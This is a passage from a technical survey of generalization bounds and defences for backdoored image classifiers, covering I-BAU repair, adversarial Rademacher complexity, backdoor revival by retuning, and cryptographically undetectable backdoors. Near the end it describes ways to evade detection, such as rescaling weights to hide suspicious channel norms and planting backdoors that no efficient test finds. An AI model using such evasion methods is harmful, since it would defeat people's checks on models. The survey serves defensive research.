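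With this change, the remaining steps of the 2017 proof give a bound of the original form, with χ replaced by χ + C_δ and one extra row inside a logarithm. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and holds for all triggers within the length limit at once. The trigger therefore enters the network bound the same way it enters the linear one.

### A trigger fixed before the clean sample

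If the attacker chose the trigger before the defender drew the clean examples, no new proof is needed. This argument is also derived from the 2017 bound, not a quoted result.

The n clean examples are independent draws from 𝒟. Adding one fixed δ to each leaves them independent, so the pairs (xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) are n independent draws from the distribution of triggered inputs with true labels. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues holds for any distribution, including this one, and the triggered inputs have length at most χ + C_δ. With probability at least 1 − ξ, every network therefore satisfies

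error on triggered inputs ≤ training margin loss under δ + Õ( (χ + C_δ) · R · ln(W)/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/ξ)/n) ).

The defender can't compute the training margin loss under δ without knowing δ. But δ is one of the triggers of length at most C_δ, so this loss is no larger than the loss under the worst of them:

training margin loss under δ ≤ max over ‖δ′‖ ≤ C_δ of the training margin loss under δ′.

The right side requires only the repaired network and the clean sample. The zero trigger is within the size limit, so the same maximum also bounds the margin loss on clean training images. A repair that makes the maximum small therefore controls both clean error and attack success, up to the complexity term. The poisoning rate doesn't appear in the bound because the argument uses only clean data. How the attacker poisoned the original training set doesn't matter either, as long as the clean sample is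 fair.

If the image format clips pixel values to between 0 and 1, a triggered image also has length at most 55.4. The trigger then doesn't raise this limit on the input norm, and its size affects the bound only through the training margin loss.

I-BAU searches for the worst trigger by taking gradient steps on a function that may have many local maxima, so it may find a less harmful one. The loss the defender observes then underestimates the quantity in the bound, and the attacker's trigger may cause a higher loss. Zeng and colleagues prove that their approximate gradient converges, but they assume that the loss is strongly convex in the trigger, which is not generally true for deep networks. I-BAU also minimizes cross-entropy, while the bound uses margin loss, so a defender who wants to use the bound would have to search again after the repair for the trigger with the highest margin loss.

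### Measurements after repair

For their main experiments on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with a poisoning rate of 20%. They used half of the 10,000 test images as the clean sample for the repair and measured the results on the other half. The fixed-trigger condition holds because the attack did not use the clean sample.

With the white-square trigger from BadNets, I-BAU reduced attack success from 98.3% to 12.3% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 83.4%. For the other six triggers, success after repair was between 3% and 18%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. When seven triggers with seven target labels were used together, average success fell from 98.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy also fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. The CIFAR-10 figures depend on when the repair stops, since Zeng and colleagues report them at the point where I-BAU had reduced accuracy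 about as much as the most effective competing defence.

They also repaired a network with far fewer clean images. The trigger was a watermark known as Trojan WM.

| Clean examples used for repair | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.96% | 84.9% |
| 5,000 | 3.4% | 83.6% |
| 2,500 | 7.0% | 82.2% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 80.1% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 76.9% |

Repairs with a smaller sample removed the backdoor almost as well but reduced accuracy. This is compatible with the bounds, which limit all errors on triggered images, not just those that help the attacker. But the bounds give no useful figure for any of these repairs, and they do not predict that 100 images would be enough.

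Zeng and colleagues tested Theorem 3 by measuring the difference between training and test error after repair, using the original trigger and averaging over five runs. For ResNet-18, the gap was 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000. It fell by a factor of 4.8 from the smallest sample to the largest, somewhat more than the factor of 3.2 that a 1/√n rate implies. Zeng and colleagues take this as agreement with their theorem, but the printed bound rises over the same range, and the measurements agree instead with the corrected version.

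Their test of network width has the opposite problem.

| Network | Width reported | Parameters | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 11.7 million | 0.35 points |
| GoogLeNet | 832 | 6.6 million | 0.27 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,024 | 8.0 million | 0.24 points |

The gap falls as width grows, and Zeng and colleagues describe this as aligned with Theorem 3, but the bound increases with W. Because W appears inside a logarithm, going from 512 to 1,024 raises the bound by only about 2.5% if nothing else changes, so the experiment could hardly have detected the increase. The widths in the table are also not the theorem's W, which includes the input dimension and is therefore at least 3,072 for all three networks.

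The networks differ in much more than width, and the differences between their gaps are tiny. If a network misclassifies about 16% of images, the choice of 5,000 test images alone shifts its measured error by about half a percentage point. The experiment therefore doesn't show that width helps, and it doesn't support the bound.

Zeng and colleagues also varied the limit C_δ, trying 0.5, 5, 10, 20 and no limit beyond requiring valid pixel values. They used GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign images, and the Trojan WM trigger, which has a length of 8.7 on that dataset. Limits above the trigger's length removed the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy, so they advise defenders to choose a large one. A larger limit increases the complexity term only modestly, since for CIFAR-10 raising C_δ from 10 to 20 increases χ + C_δ by 15%. The worst-case training loss could rise much more, but an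 approximate search may not find that increase.

### Triggers that do not add a shared pattern

The bounds assume that the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. Zeng and colleagues also tested I-BAU against four attacks that depart from this assumption in some way.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
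| Image replacement | Replaces the whole image with one fixed picture | 100% → 0% | 83.8% → 82.1% |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 99.6% → 10.8% | 94.4% → 92.9% |
| Input-aware attack | Generates a different pattern for each image | 99.2% → 9.6% | 87.3% → 86.5% |
| Hidden trigger | Poisons with optimized noise instead of the visible trigger | 89.0% → 11.1% | 73.4% → 84.6% |

The hidden-trigger attack reached only 18.3% success at the original noise limit of 16, so the limit had to be raised to 50. The attack also reduced clean accuracy, which the repair restored.

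Part of the fixed-trigger argument still holds in these cases. If the attacker changes images by any rule T fixed in advance, the changed images T(xᵢ) are still independent, and the 2017 bound applies to them. But a warp is not an added pattern, so the worst added pattern may cause less loss than the warp. The last step of the argument then fails, and this theory does not explain I-BAU's success against WaNet.

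Image replacement shows a different limitation. Every triggered image is the same picture, so no network can recover the true labels. With ten equally common classes, any network's error on these images is at least 90%. Any valid bound on that error must be at least 0.9, even though the repair reduced attack success to zero, because a network can avoid the attacker's label and still be wrong.

A defender could avoid the unreliable search by using a certificate, a proof that no change below a given size alters a model's output. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) points out that such a certificate also protects against backdoors that act like universal perturbations. The certificate doesn't help against semantic or physical triggers, such as an object in the scene, and an attack that is small by a different measure can evade it.

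### Where later tests found failures

I-BAU performed much less evenly in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and gave the defender 5% of the clean training data. After repair, the attack success rate was 1.5% for BadNets, 2.8% for WaNet, 46.4% for a blended trigger, and 93.6% and 99.7% for two clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus. The average over all eight was 33.8%. Most of the other defences tested also failed on the clean-label attacks. Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures to backdoor features being entangled with the features the network needs for clean images.

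The Narcissus result is informative because its trigger is a single noise pattern, the kind the bounds cover. If no pixel changes by more than 16/255, the limit Yu and colleagues used in their tests, the pattern's length on CIFAR-10 is at most 3.5, well within a limit of 10. A repaired network that still responds to such a trigger must either have a high worst-case training loss or behave very differently on new images than on the clean sample. The small error gaps that Zeng and colleagues measured make the second explanation unlikely. Probably either the search missed the trigger, or the repair found it but could not reduce the loss. A defender would notice a loss that stayed high, but not a missed trigger.

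A repair that lowers attack success may still leave much of the backdoor in the weights. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. They did the same with a network that had never had a backdoor. The table gives attack success for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an original poisoning rate of 5%.

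| Attack | After I-BAU | After I-BAU and retuning | Clean network after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.6% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Blended | 5.8% | 100% | 8.1% |
| SSBA | 1.6% | 94.0% | 1.3% |
| Label-consistent | 2.5% | 99.3% | 1.3% |

For the blended trigger, a single poisoned image was enough to restore the backdoor. The effect was weaker in ResNet-50, where retuning restored the BadNets backdoor to only 18% and the label-consistent one to 24%, but the other two still returned to more than 90%. These results do not contradict the bounds, because retuning produces a different network, whose worst-case training loss may be high. A low error for the repaired network does not imply a low error for networks a few training steps away.

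Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired network. They trained a generator to add a small perturbation to images that already carried the trigger. The perturbations raised the attack success rate by an average of 66 percentage points across five repair methods. Training against one shared pattern offers no guarantee against them, because they differ from image to image.

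They attribute the easy revival to how close the repaired weights are to the poisoned ones. When they mixed the two sets of weights, attack success for the usual repair methods rose above 20% once the poisoned weights made up more than about half of the mixture. For networks fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels, attack success stayed low until the poisoned share exceeded 80%. Retuning also failed to revive the backdoor in those networks. For ResNet-18 at the same 5% poisoning rate, attack success after retuning averaged 2.2% over the four attacks.

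A defender who draws the clean sample after the poisoned weights are fixed can use those weights as the reference matrices in the 2017 bound. The bound is then smaller when the repair changes the network less. Zeng and colleagues use zero as the reference, so their bound does not have this property. A defender who tried to tighten their bound by measuring from the poisoned weights would favour repairs that stay close to those weights, but Min and colleagues found that backdoors return most easily after such repairs.

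## Perturbations chosen for each input: adversarial Rademacher complexity

I-BAU trains a network to withstand one pattern added to every image, but an attacker can compute a different perturbation for each image, as Yu and colleagues did with their combined trigger. Researchers have studied this stronger attacker mainly through adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that an unpoisoned network misclassifies them. The bounds from this work limit the error under the worst small change to each input. A small enough trigger is one such change, so the bounds also apply to backdoors.

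### The worst loss near each image

Suppose the attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε. The images the attacker can reach from an image x form a ball of radius ε around x, where distance is the largest change to any pixel (written ‖·‖∞). The robust error of a network is the probability that it mislabels at least one image in the ball around a new clean image.

To bound it, Yin and colleagues replace the loss of each function f by its worst value in the ball:

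worst loss at (x, y) = max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f(x′), y).

Adversarial Rademacher complexity, written Rad_ε here, is the Rademacher complexity of these worst losses. Khim and Loh introduced the same quantity independently in 2018. The standard bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so with n independent clean examples and probability at least 1 − ξ, every network in the class satisfies

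robust error ≤ robust training margin loss + 2 × Rad_ε + 3√(ln(2/ξ)/2n).

The robust training margin loss is each example's worst margin loss, averaged over the n examples. The remaining step is to find Rad_ε, which is easy for linear classifiers but hard for networks.

### Linear classifiers and the number of pixels

Take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a linear classifier with margin y⟨w, x⟩. To lower the margin as far as possible, the attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction hurts. Pixel j then costs ε|wⱼ|, so

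worst margin = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The maximum has disappeared from the formula.

Now attach the random signs. Let u = σ₁y₁x₁ + … + σₙyₙxₙ and let s be the sum of the signs. The complexity of the worst margins is 1/n times the average of

max over w of ( ⟨w, u⟩ − εs‖w‖₁ ).

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the two maxima. The first gives the ordinary complexity. In the second, the best choice when s is positive is w = 0, which contributes nothing. When s is negative, the best choice is the w with the largest ‖w‖₁. If w has length at most C and there are d pixel values, that largest sum is C√d, reached when all weights have the same size. The negative part of s averages at most √n/2. Therefore

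complexity of worst margins ≤ ordinary complexity + εC√d/(2√n).

Yin and colleagues prove this bound without the factor of 2 in the denominator. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, obtain the smaller constant by the argument above. They also prove that the complexity is at least its ordinary value and at least εC√d/(2√(2n)), so the dependence on √d is unavoidable. Yin and colleagues state similar lower bounds, but their proof treats an upper bound on the complexity as an exact value, a step the later proof avoids.

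For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and √d = 55.4. At ε = 8/255, a common choice in this research, ε√d is 1.74. With C = 1 and n = 50,000, the extra term is 0.0039, or 0.0078 with Yin and colleagues' constant. The upper bound on the ordinary complexity is 0.248, so an extra term of 0.0039 increases it by less than 2%.

The attacker has a much larger effect on the training loss. If the weights are spread evenly over the pixels, every margin falls by 1.74. Each training image then needs a clean margin of at least 2.74 for the robust margin loss at γ = 1 to be zero.

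Limiting ‖w‖₁ instead of the length of w removes the extra term's dependence on dimension. If ‖w‖₁ is at most C, the term becomes εC/(2√n), which is 0.00007 for the same numbers with C = 1. But a vector of length 1 with evenly spread weights has ‖w‖₁ = 55.4, and raising C enough to include it brings the extra term back to 0.0039. The constraint therefore helps only if a few pixels are enough to classify the images.

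Yin and colleagues tested both effects on handwritten digits, using linear classifiers trained on 1,000 images against the worst perturbations. Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values reduced the gap between robust training and test error. To vary the dimension, they shrank the 784-pixel images to 196 pixels or enlarged them to 3,136, rescaling the pixel values so that each image kept its length. The gap grew with the number of pixels. This fits the formula, because quadrupling d at a fixed ε doubles the length of the largest perturbation relative to the image.

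The √d comes from measuring the perturbation pixel by pixel. Awasthi and colleagues allow the attacker's limit to apply to any r-norm of the perturbation and the learner's limit to any p-norm of the weights. In general the dimension enters through the factor

max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)).

When r = ∞, this is √d for p = 2 and 1 for p = 1. It is also 1 when both limits are on Euclidean length (r = p = 2), so an attacker limited in this way causes no dimension penalty.

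### Why hidden layers cause trouble

The usual proofs for networks handle one layer at a time. A method called peeling bounds the complexity of an L-layer network by that of its first L − 1 layers on the same images. The covering argument of Bartlett and colleagues also relies on fixed training images.

With a maximum inside the loss, the images are no longer fixed, because the worst perturbation of x depends on every weight in the network, including the last layer's. For example, if we reverse the signs of the last layer's weights, the perturbation that lowered a score most now raises it most. Removing the last layer therefore changes the images on which the remaining layers are evaluated, so the induction fails. Two networks that differ slightly may also have different worst images, so a proof can't simply compare their outputs on a common input.

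For one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues bound the complexity directly. Their bound has an extra factor of about √(d(h + 1) ln 36) compared with the linear case, where h is the number of hidden units. For 3,072 pixel values and 100 hidden units, this factor is about 1,050. They call the dependence on h problematic because it requires a much larger sample.

A second theorem replaces this factor with counts that depend on the data. In a ReLU network, each worst-case image produces a pattern of positive, negative and zero hidden units. The network acts as a linear function on images that share a pattern, so the linear argument applies to each such group. The bound then depends on how many groups a network can create and how many ways the images can be divided into groups. The paper's main text gives an upper bound only for the number of groups, and only under further assumptions. The theorem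 also requires r to be finite, which excludes the pixel-by-pixel limit used in most experiments.

### Bounds on a substitute loss

Another way to avoid the maximum is to replace the worst loss with a surrogate that is easier to analyse. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation, an easier optimization problem whose optimal value is never lower than the true worst loss. If they limit the sum of the absolute values of the first-layer weights, their bound has no explicit power of d.

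This bounds the robust error, but not the robust gap, which is robust error minus robust training error. Suppose the robust training error is 5%, the average surrogate loss on the training set is 60%, and the remaining terms add 2%. The theorem then guarantees a robust error of at most 62%, which allows a gap of 57 points. The surrogate's complexity can be small while the gap is large, because the complexity does not include the difference between the surrogate loss and the true worst loss on the training set.

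Gao and Wang analysed a weaker surrogate, the loss after a single gradient step. This can be far lower than the worst-case loss, so their bound doesn't limit robust error either. The bound also requires the size of the loss gradient to exceed some positive constant everywhere, and it grows to infinity as that constant approaches zero.

For a defender worried about a trigger, a bound on robust error is enough. I-BAU's search can miss the trigger, and a surrogate that never falls below the worst loss would solve this problem. But a loose surrogate may give a high loss for a network that is robust.

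### A bound for deep networks

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, give what they describe as the first bound on the true adversarial complexity of networks with any number of layers. Their proof starts by comparing two networks at one image. Let h₁ and h₂ be their losses as functions of the perturbed image, and let x₁ and x₂ be the images in the ball where each loss is highest. Suppose h₁(x₁) is the larger of the two maxima. Since h₂ is nowhere higher than at x₂,

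h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂) ≤ h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₁).

The right side compares both networks at the same image. If h₂ has the larger maximum, the shared image is x₂ instead. Xiao and colleagues call this image an intermediate adversarial example, and the proof doesn't require its location.

But the shared image changes with the pair of networks, so covering each layer's outputs on fixed inputs still fails. Xiao and colleagues instead cover the weight matrices, choosing a finite set of representatives for each layer so that every allowed matrix lies close to one of them. Replacing every matrix by its representative changes the network's output only slightly on all images in the ball at once, so the argument doesn't depend on which image is the worst.

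The cost is that the number of representatives grows exponentially with the number of weights. Dudley's integral turns this into a square root. For ReLU networks with several classes and a per-pixel limit ε, the theorem gives

Rad_ε ≤ 48/(γ√n) × √d · (B + ε) × √(K ln(3L)) × ∏ᵢFᵢ.

B is the largest pixel value, K is the number of weights, and L is the number of layers. Fᵢ is the upper limit on the Frobenius norm of layer i, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the attacker's limit is on ordinary length, the √d disappears and B becomes the largest length of an image. Xiao and colleagues use this ordinary-length form to summarize their result, and write the dependence on network size as W√(L ln L), where W is the network's width. Their experiments, however, use the per-pixel limit.

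They compare this with two ordinary bounds. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues has a correction factor between L^(3/2) and L^(3/2)·W, which depends on width and depth in a similar way. But it multiplies spectral norms, while the adversarial bound multiplies Frobenius norms, which can each be √W times larger. They leave out this difference, which could be a factor of up to 10¹⁰ for ten layers of width 100. A later bound by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir also uses Frobenius norms, but its correction factor is only √L, so the adversarial bound is worse by a factor of W√(ln L) even at ε = 0.

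Whether this extra factor is necessary remains open. Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound, for certain data and a linear activation, that depends on the norms, the image size and ε but not on width or depth.

The theorem is vacuous for CIFAR-10 whatever the weights are. As with the 2017 bound, the norms cancel whenever γ is small enough that at least one training image has zero robust margin loss. The term 2 × Rad_ε then exceeds 20 at n = 50,000, even for two layers with a single hidden unit. Xiao and colleagues report values above 10⁹ for the VGG networks in their experiments and call this the main limitation of the result.

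Other recent work extends the method to different models without tightening the bounds for ordinary deep networks. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) also uses a covering argument and keeps the maximum. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) studies networks whose layers imitate the steps of an optimization algorithm. The paper defines adversarial complexity without a maximum, which removes the main difficulty. Mustafa and colleagues (2024), cited in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), present bounds on adversarial risk that they call non-vacuous, but these bounds are for stochastic networks.

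### Robust gaps measured on VGG networks

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks, a family of convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained some normally and others adversarially, on perturbed images with their correct labels. They computed each perturbation at ε = 8/255 with PGD, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, using 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. The results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

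| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Normal | Perturbed | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | Perturbed | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

The network in the second row is useless even though its generalization gap is zero. A bound on the gap therefore helps only if the robust training error is also small.

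Xiao and colleagues explain the other three gaps with two factors in their bounds. Adversarially trained networks had larger norms relative to their margins, which fits their larger gap on clean images. In a test of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the smallest ratio for an adversarially trained network was 6.01 × 10¹², about three times the 1.90 × 10¹² for a normally trained one. Moderate weight decay narrowed the robust gap but raised the training error. At the strongest setting in that test, 0.009, the gap vanished because the network had learned nothing, with training and test error both at 90%.

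The adversarially trained network has a larger gap on perturbed images (58.90 points) than on clean ones (26.34). Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the second factor, the constant in front of the norms, which grows with ε. But with pixel values up to 1, going from B to B + ε raises the bound by only 3%. Almost all of the difference between the two constants comes from the factor W√(ln L), which is above 5,000 for 19 layers and a width of at least 3,072, whereas the measured gap on perturbed images is only 2.2 times the gap on clean ones. The experiments support a link between norms and gaps, but not this constant as an explanation for the larger gap.

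### Triggers inside the ball

Suppose a trigger changes no pixel by more than ε. The triggered version of any image then lies in the ball around that image. If the network mislabels it, the image counts towards the robust error, so

error on triggered inputs ≤ robust error.

As with I-BAU, dividing this limit by 0.9 gives an upper bound on the attack success rate for images outside the target class. The guarantee covers triggers that differ from image to image and triggers the attacker designs after seeing the finished network.

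The learner can also obtain it from a poisoned training set. The following bound is a derivation, not a quoted result. If the attacker replaced a fraction ρ of N independent clean examples in any way, the argument behind the additive clean-error bound gives

robust error ≤ robust training margin loss on the poisoned set + ρ + 2 × Rad_ε + 3√(ln(2/ξ)/2N),

with Rad_ε measured on the original clean examples. Ordinary training error gives no such protection after clean-label poisoning, since the training set contains no stamped trucks. Robust training covers them anyway, because the stamped version of each training truck lies in its ball, and the loss is high unless the network labels it "truck".

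The same inequality holds when a backdoor with a small trigger works, but it doesn't help the defender. With the combined trigger of Yu and colleagues, at 16/255, the network gave 93% of all triggered images the target label, "bird". At most 10% of the images were birds, so the network mislabelled at least 83% of them. Its robust error at ε = 16/255 is therefore at least 83%, and so is any valid upper bound on that error. A high value isn't a sign of poisoning either, since the normally trained VGG-19 had a robust error of 100% at half that ε without any backdoor.

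Adversarial training lowers the robust error, but not enough for a strong guarantee. Even ignoring the complexity term and treating the measured 58.92% as the true robust error, the attack could succeed on up to 65% of images outside the target class. Xiao and colleagues cite newer methods with a robust test error of about 40%, which would lower this limit to 44%. The true robust error may be higher than measured, because PGD can miss some harmful perturbations. A particular trigger usually does less damage than the worst perturbation of each image, and Yu and colleagues measured only 15% attack success after adversarial training.

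### Patches, and one trigger for every image

A visible patch usually lies outside the ball. The black-and-white corner pattern from BadNets turns some dark pixels white, a change of nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for ε = 8/255. Enlarging the ball doesn't help, because at ε = 0.5 a uniformly grey image lies in the ball around every image. The network gives that grey image one label, which is wrong for 90% of the images, so no network can have a robust error below 90%. An attacker who poisons with a faint trigger and magnifies it at test time, as in *Narcissus*, can also push images outside the ball.

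The bounds for one shared trigger can allow much larger changes because the attacker is weaker. For any network, the worst shared trigger causes no more average loss than the worst perturbations chosen separately for each image. For example, if a linear classifier on a balanced two-class problem has margins that are all positive but smaller than ε‖w‖₁, separate perturbations can make it misclassify every image. A shared trigger shifts all scores by the same amount, so pushing one class across the boundary moves the other further onto the correct side, and the error is at most 50%.

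A shared trigger also preserves the distance between two images, because it adds the same vector to both, as long as no pixel value is clipped. Separate perturbations can make images of a bird and a truck identical if they are less than 2ε apart, and then no network can label both correctly.

For linear classifiers, however, the extra term grows with dimension at the same rate whether the perturbations are shared or separate. A shared trigger with a per-pixel limit ε has length at most ε√d, so the earlier bound for shared triggers gives an extra term of εC√d/√n, compared with εC√d/(2√n) for separate perturbations. The term for shared triggers is twice as large only because that bound covers every possible trigger, including those that raise the margins. Separate perturbations don't add more complexity because the attacker chooses them to raise the loss, without regard to the random signs.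 They therefore lower every margin by the same ε‖w‖₁, and the signs cancel as before.

For deep networks under a per-pixel limit, √d again appears for both shared triggers and separate perturbations. Yin and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable for separate perturbations if only the product of the spectral norms is limited. The known bounds differ in how they depend on network size. For a shared trigger, the corrected version of the bound by Zeng and colleagues keeps the ordinary bound's norm-based correction factor and otherwise depends on width only logarithmically. For separate perturbations, the bound by Xiao and colleagues contains the square root of the number of weights.

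## Why a clean and a backdoored network can receive the same bound

Let F and G be two image classifiers of the same width and depth that give the same label to every image without a trigger. F labels every triggered image "bird", while G classifies triggered images correctly. A user with 5,000 clean labelled images wants to know whether a generalization bound can reveal the backdoor in F.

F and G make the same mistakes on these images. The complexity and confidence terms of the standard bound depend only on the hypothesis class and the number of images, so both networks receive the same bound.

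F and G have the same clean error, so the bound is not wrong, and neither a tighter bound nor the exact clean error would distinguish them. The argument only requires a class that contains both networks.

Computing the bound on a poisoned training set doesn't solve the problem. The bound in Theorem 4.1 of Yu and colleagues depends on the network only through its training error, so the backdoored network F and the clean network G get the same value if both fit a clean-label poisoned set. The result is worse when the poisoning changes labels, because F can fit the stamped images and G cannot, so the bound on clean error is lower for F.

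### How much a trigger must raise the norms

A bound that uses each network's own weights could give F and G different values. For example, the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues depends on S/γ, where S is the product of the layers' spectral norms and γ is the margin. A network that reacts strongly to a small trigger must greatly amplify some changes to its input, so one might expect S/γ to be higher for F.

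A short calculation, which is not from the literature, shows how much higher it has to be. Suppose F scores "truck" at least γ above "bird" on a clean truck, and "bird" at least γ above "truck" once the trigger δ is added. The difference between the two scores then changes by at least 2γ. For a ReLU network it can change by at most √2·S·‖δ‖, so

S/γ ≥ √2/‖δ‖.

The 3 × 3 corner pattern changes nine pixels in three colour channels, or 27 values, by at most 1 each. The length of this change is at most 5.2, so S/γ must be at least 0.27. Clean networks are far above this minimum. Xiao and colleagues reported a ratio of about 10¹² for a normally trained VGG network, although they used the larger Frobenius norms. A backdoor therefore doesn't force S/γ above the values that clean networks already have. Whether backdoors raise S/γ in practice has to be measured.

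### Measured norms in backdoored networks

The clearest measurements compare parts of one network. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each responding to a particular pattern in its input. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much a change in the image can change each channel's output. The bound is the norm of the channel's own weights times the spectral norms of all earlier layers. Channels in the same layer share those earlier layers, so we can compare them using only the norms of their own weights.

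In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, adding the trigger changed the outputs of a few channels in some layers far more than the rest. Most of these channels also had unusually large norms.

This suggested a repair that needs no data. In each layer, Zheng and colleagues removed every channel whose norm was more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. They tested the repair on seven attacks, mostly at ρ = 10%. The table shows the results for five attacks and the average over all seven.

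| Attack | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% → 1.4% | 93.9% → 93.5% |
| Blended | 99.6% → 1.9% | 94.2% → 94.1% |
| Label-consistent | 100% → 2.8% | 93.1% → 91.9% |
| Input-aware | 97.9% → 9.9% | 93.9% → 92.8% |
| WaNet | 99.7% → 0.6% | 94.5% → 94.1% |
| Average of seven | 98.7% → 2.8% | 94.0% → 93.4% |

So the norms contain information about these backdoors. They separate backdoor channels least clearly in the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues. This attack has the narrowest range of thresholds that remove the backdoor without harming accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the norms of its backdoor channels are less extreme. With 1% poison, attack success after the repair was about 10%. (Their table lists this figure under 10% poison, but its labels appear to be reversed, because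 the "1%" rows mostly repeat the main results.) The best threshold also depends on the architecture. For VGG-16 it was about nine standard deviations, a value that did not work for the other networks.

These results do not make the norm-based bound better at distinguishing a backdoored network from a clean one. The repair relies on outliers within a layer, while the bound multiplies one number per layer, and a few unusual channels may hardly change the product. *BAN* (2024), which proposes a different backdoor defence, notes that Zheng and colleagues do not thoroughly discuss how the channel-level constant relates to that of the whole network, and that estimates of such constants from data are usually too high. A clean network can also have channels with large norms, so an outlier does not prove that there is a backdoor.

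An attacker who controls the weights can also hide the outliers. In a plain ReLU network, the attacker can divide a channel's weights and bias by ten and multiply the next layer's weights on that channel by ten. This reduces the channel's norm tenfold without changing any output. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes an attack that, after every training epoch, computes the measure of Zheng and colleagues for each channel and resets the weights of suspicious channels to the layer's average. This attack requires control of training, which an attacker who only supplies poisoned data doesn't have.

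### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who trains the model can evade more than one measure. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any input's classification by altering the input slightly. They prove two guarantees for the company, which differ in what the client can see.

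The company can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that, if the client can only query the model, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The two models are an extreme case of F and G. They make the same errors on any data the client could efficiently assemble without the key, so a bound based on those errors and the size of the class is the same for both.

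A client who receives all the weights and the training data may still be unable to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The company training the network runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For networks with cosine units, the proof relies on the assumed hardness of certain lattice problems, as does post-quantum cryptography. For ReLU units, it relies on the assumed hardness of finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

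This second result also limits what norm-based bounds can detect. A client can efficiently compute spectral norms and margins from the weights and the data. If a bound built from them reliably differed between honest and backdoored networks of this kind, the client could use it to distinguish the two efficiently, which the theorem rules out under its assumptions.

Bounds on robust error have the same limitation. Suppose the honest training algorithm produces networks whose predictions no small perturbation can change. In the backdoored version, every input has a small perturbation that changes its predicted label, so the robust error is high. The bound on robust error remains true because the robust training loss is also high. But no efficient algorithm can detect the high loss, because doing so would expose the backdoor.

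Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction with random hidden layers as a proof of concept, because practitioners usually train all of a network's layers. They also doubt that poisoned data alone could plant an undetectable backdoor, since existing defences find traces of poisoning in a network's internal representations.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to deep networks under three restrictions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers, the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be integers in a limited range. Even with unlimited computing time, a test can distinguish clean from backdoored networks with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, or roughly 0.1 for a hundredfold compression.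 Unlike an ordinary trigger, however, their backdoor makes a large change to the input that barely moves the output.

They also criticise the 2022 paper for not checking whether the key gives its owner any real advantage. They report that in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

### Poisoning is easier to reverse

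An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor that enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If ordinary training on such examples produces a network that recognises new triggers, that training procedure can learn the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as well as the network learned it.

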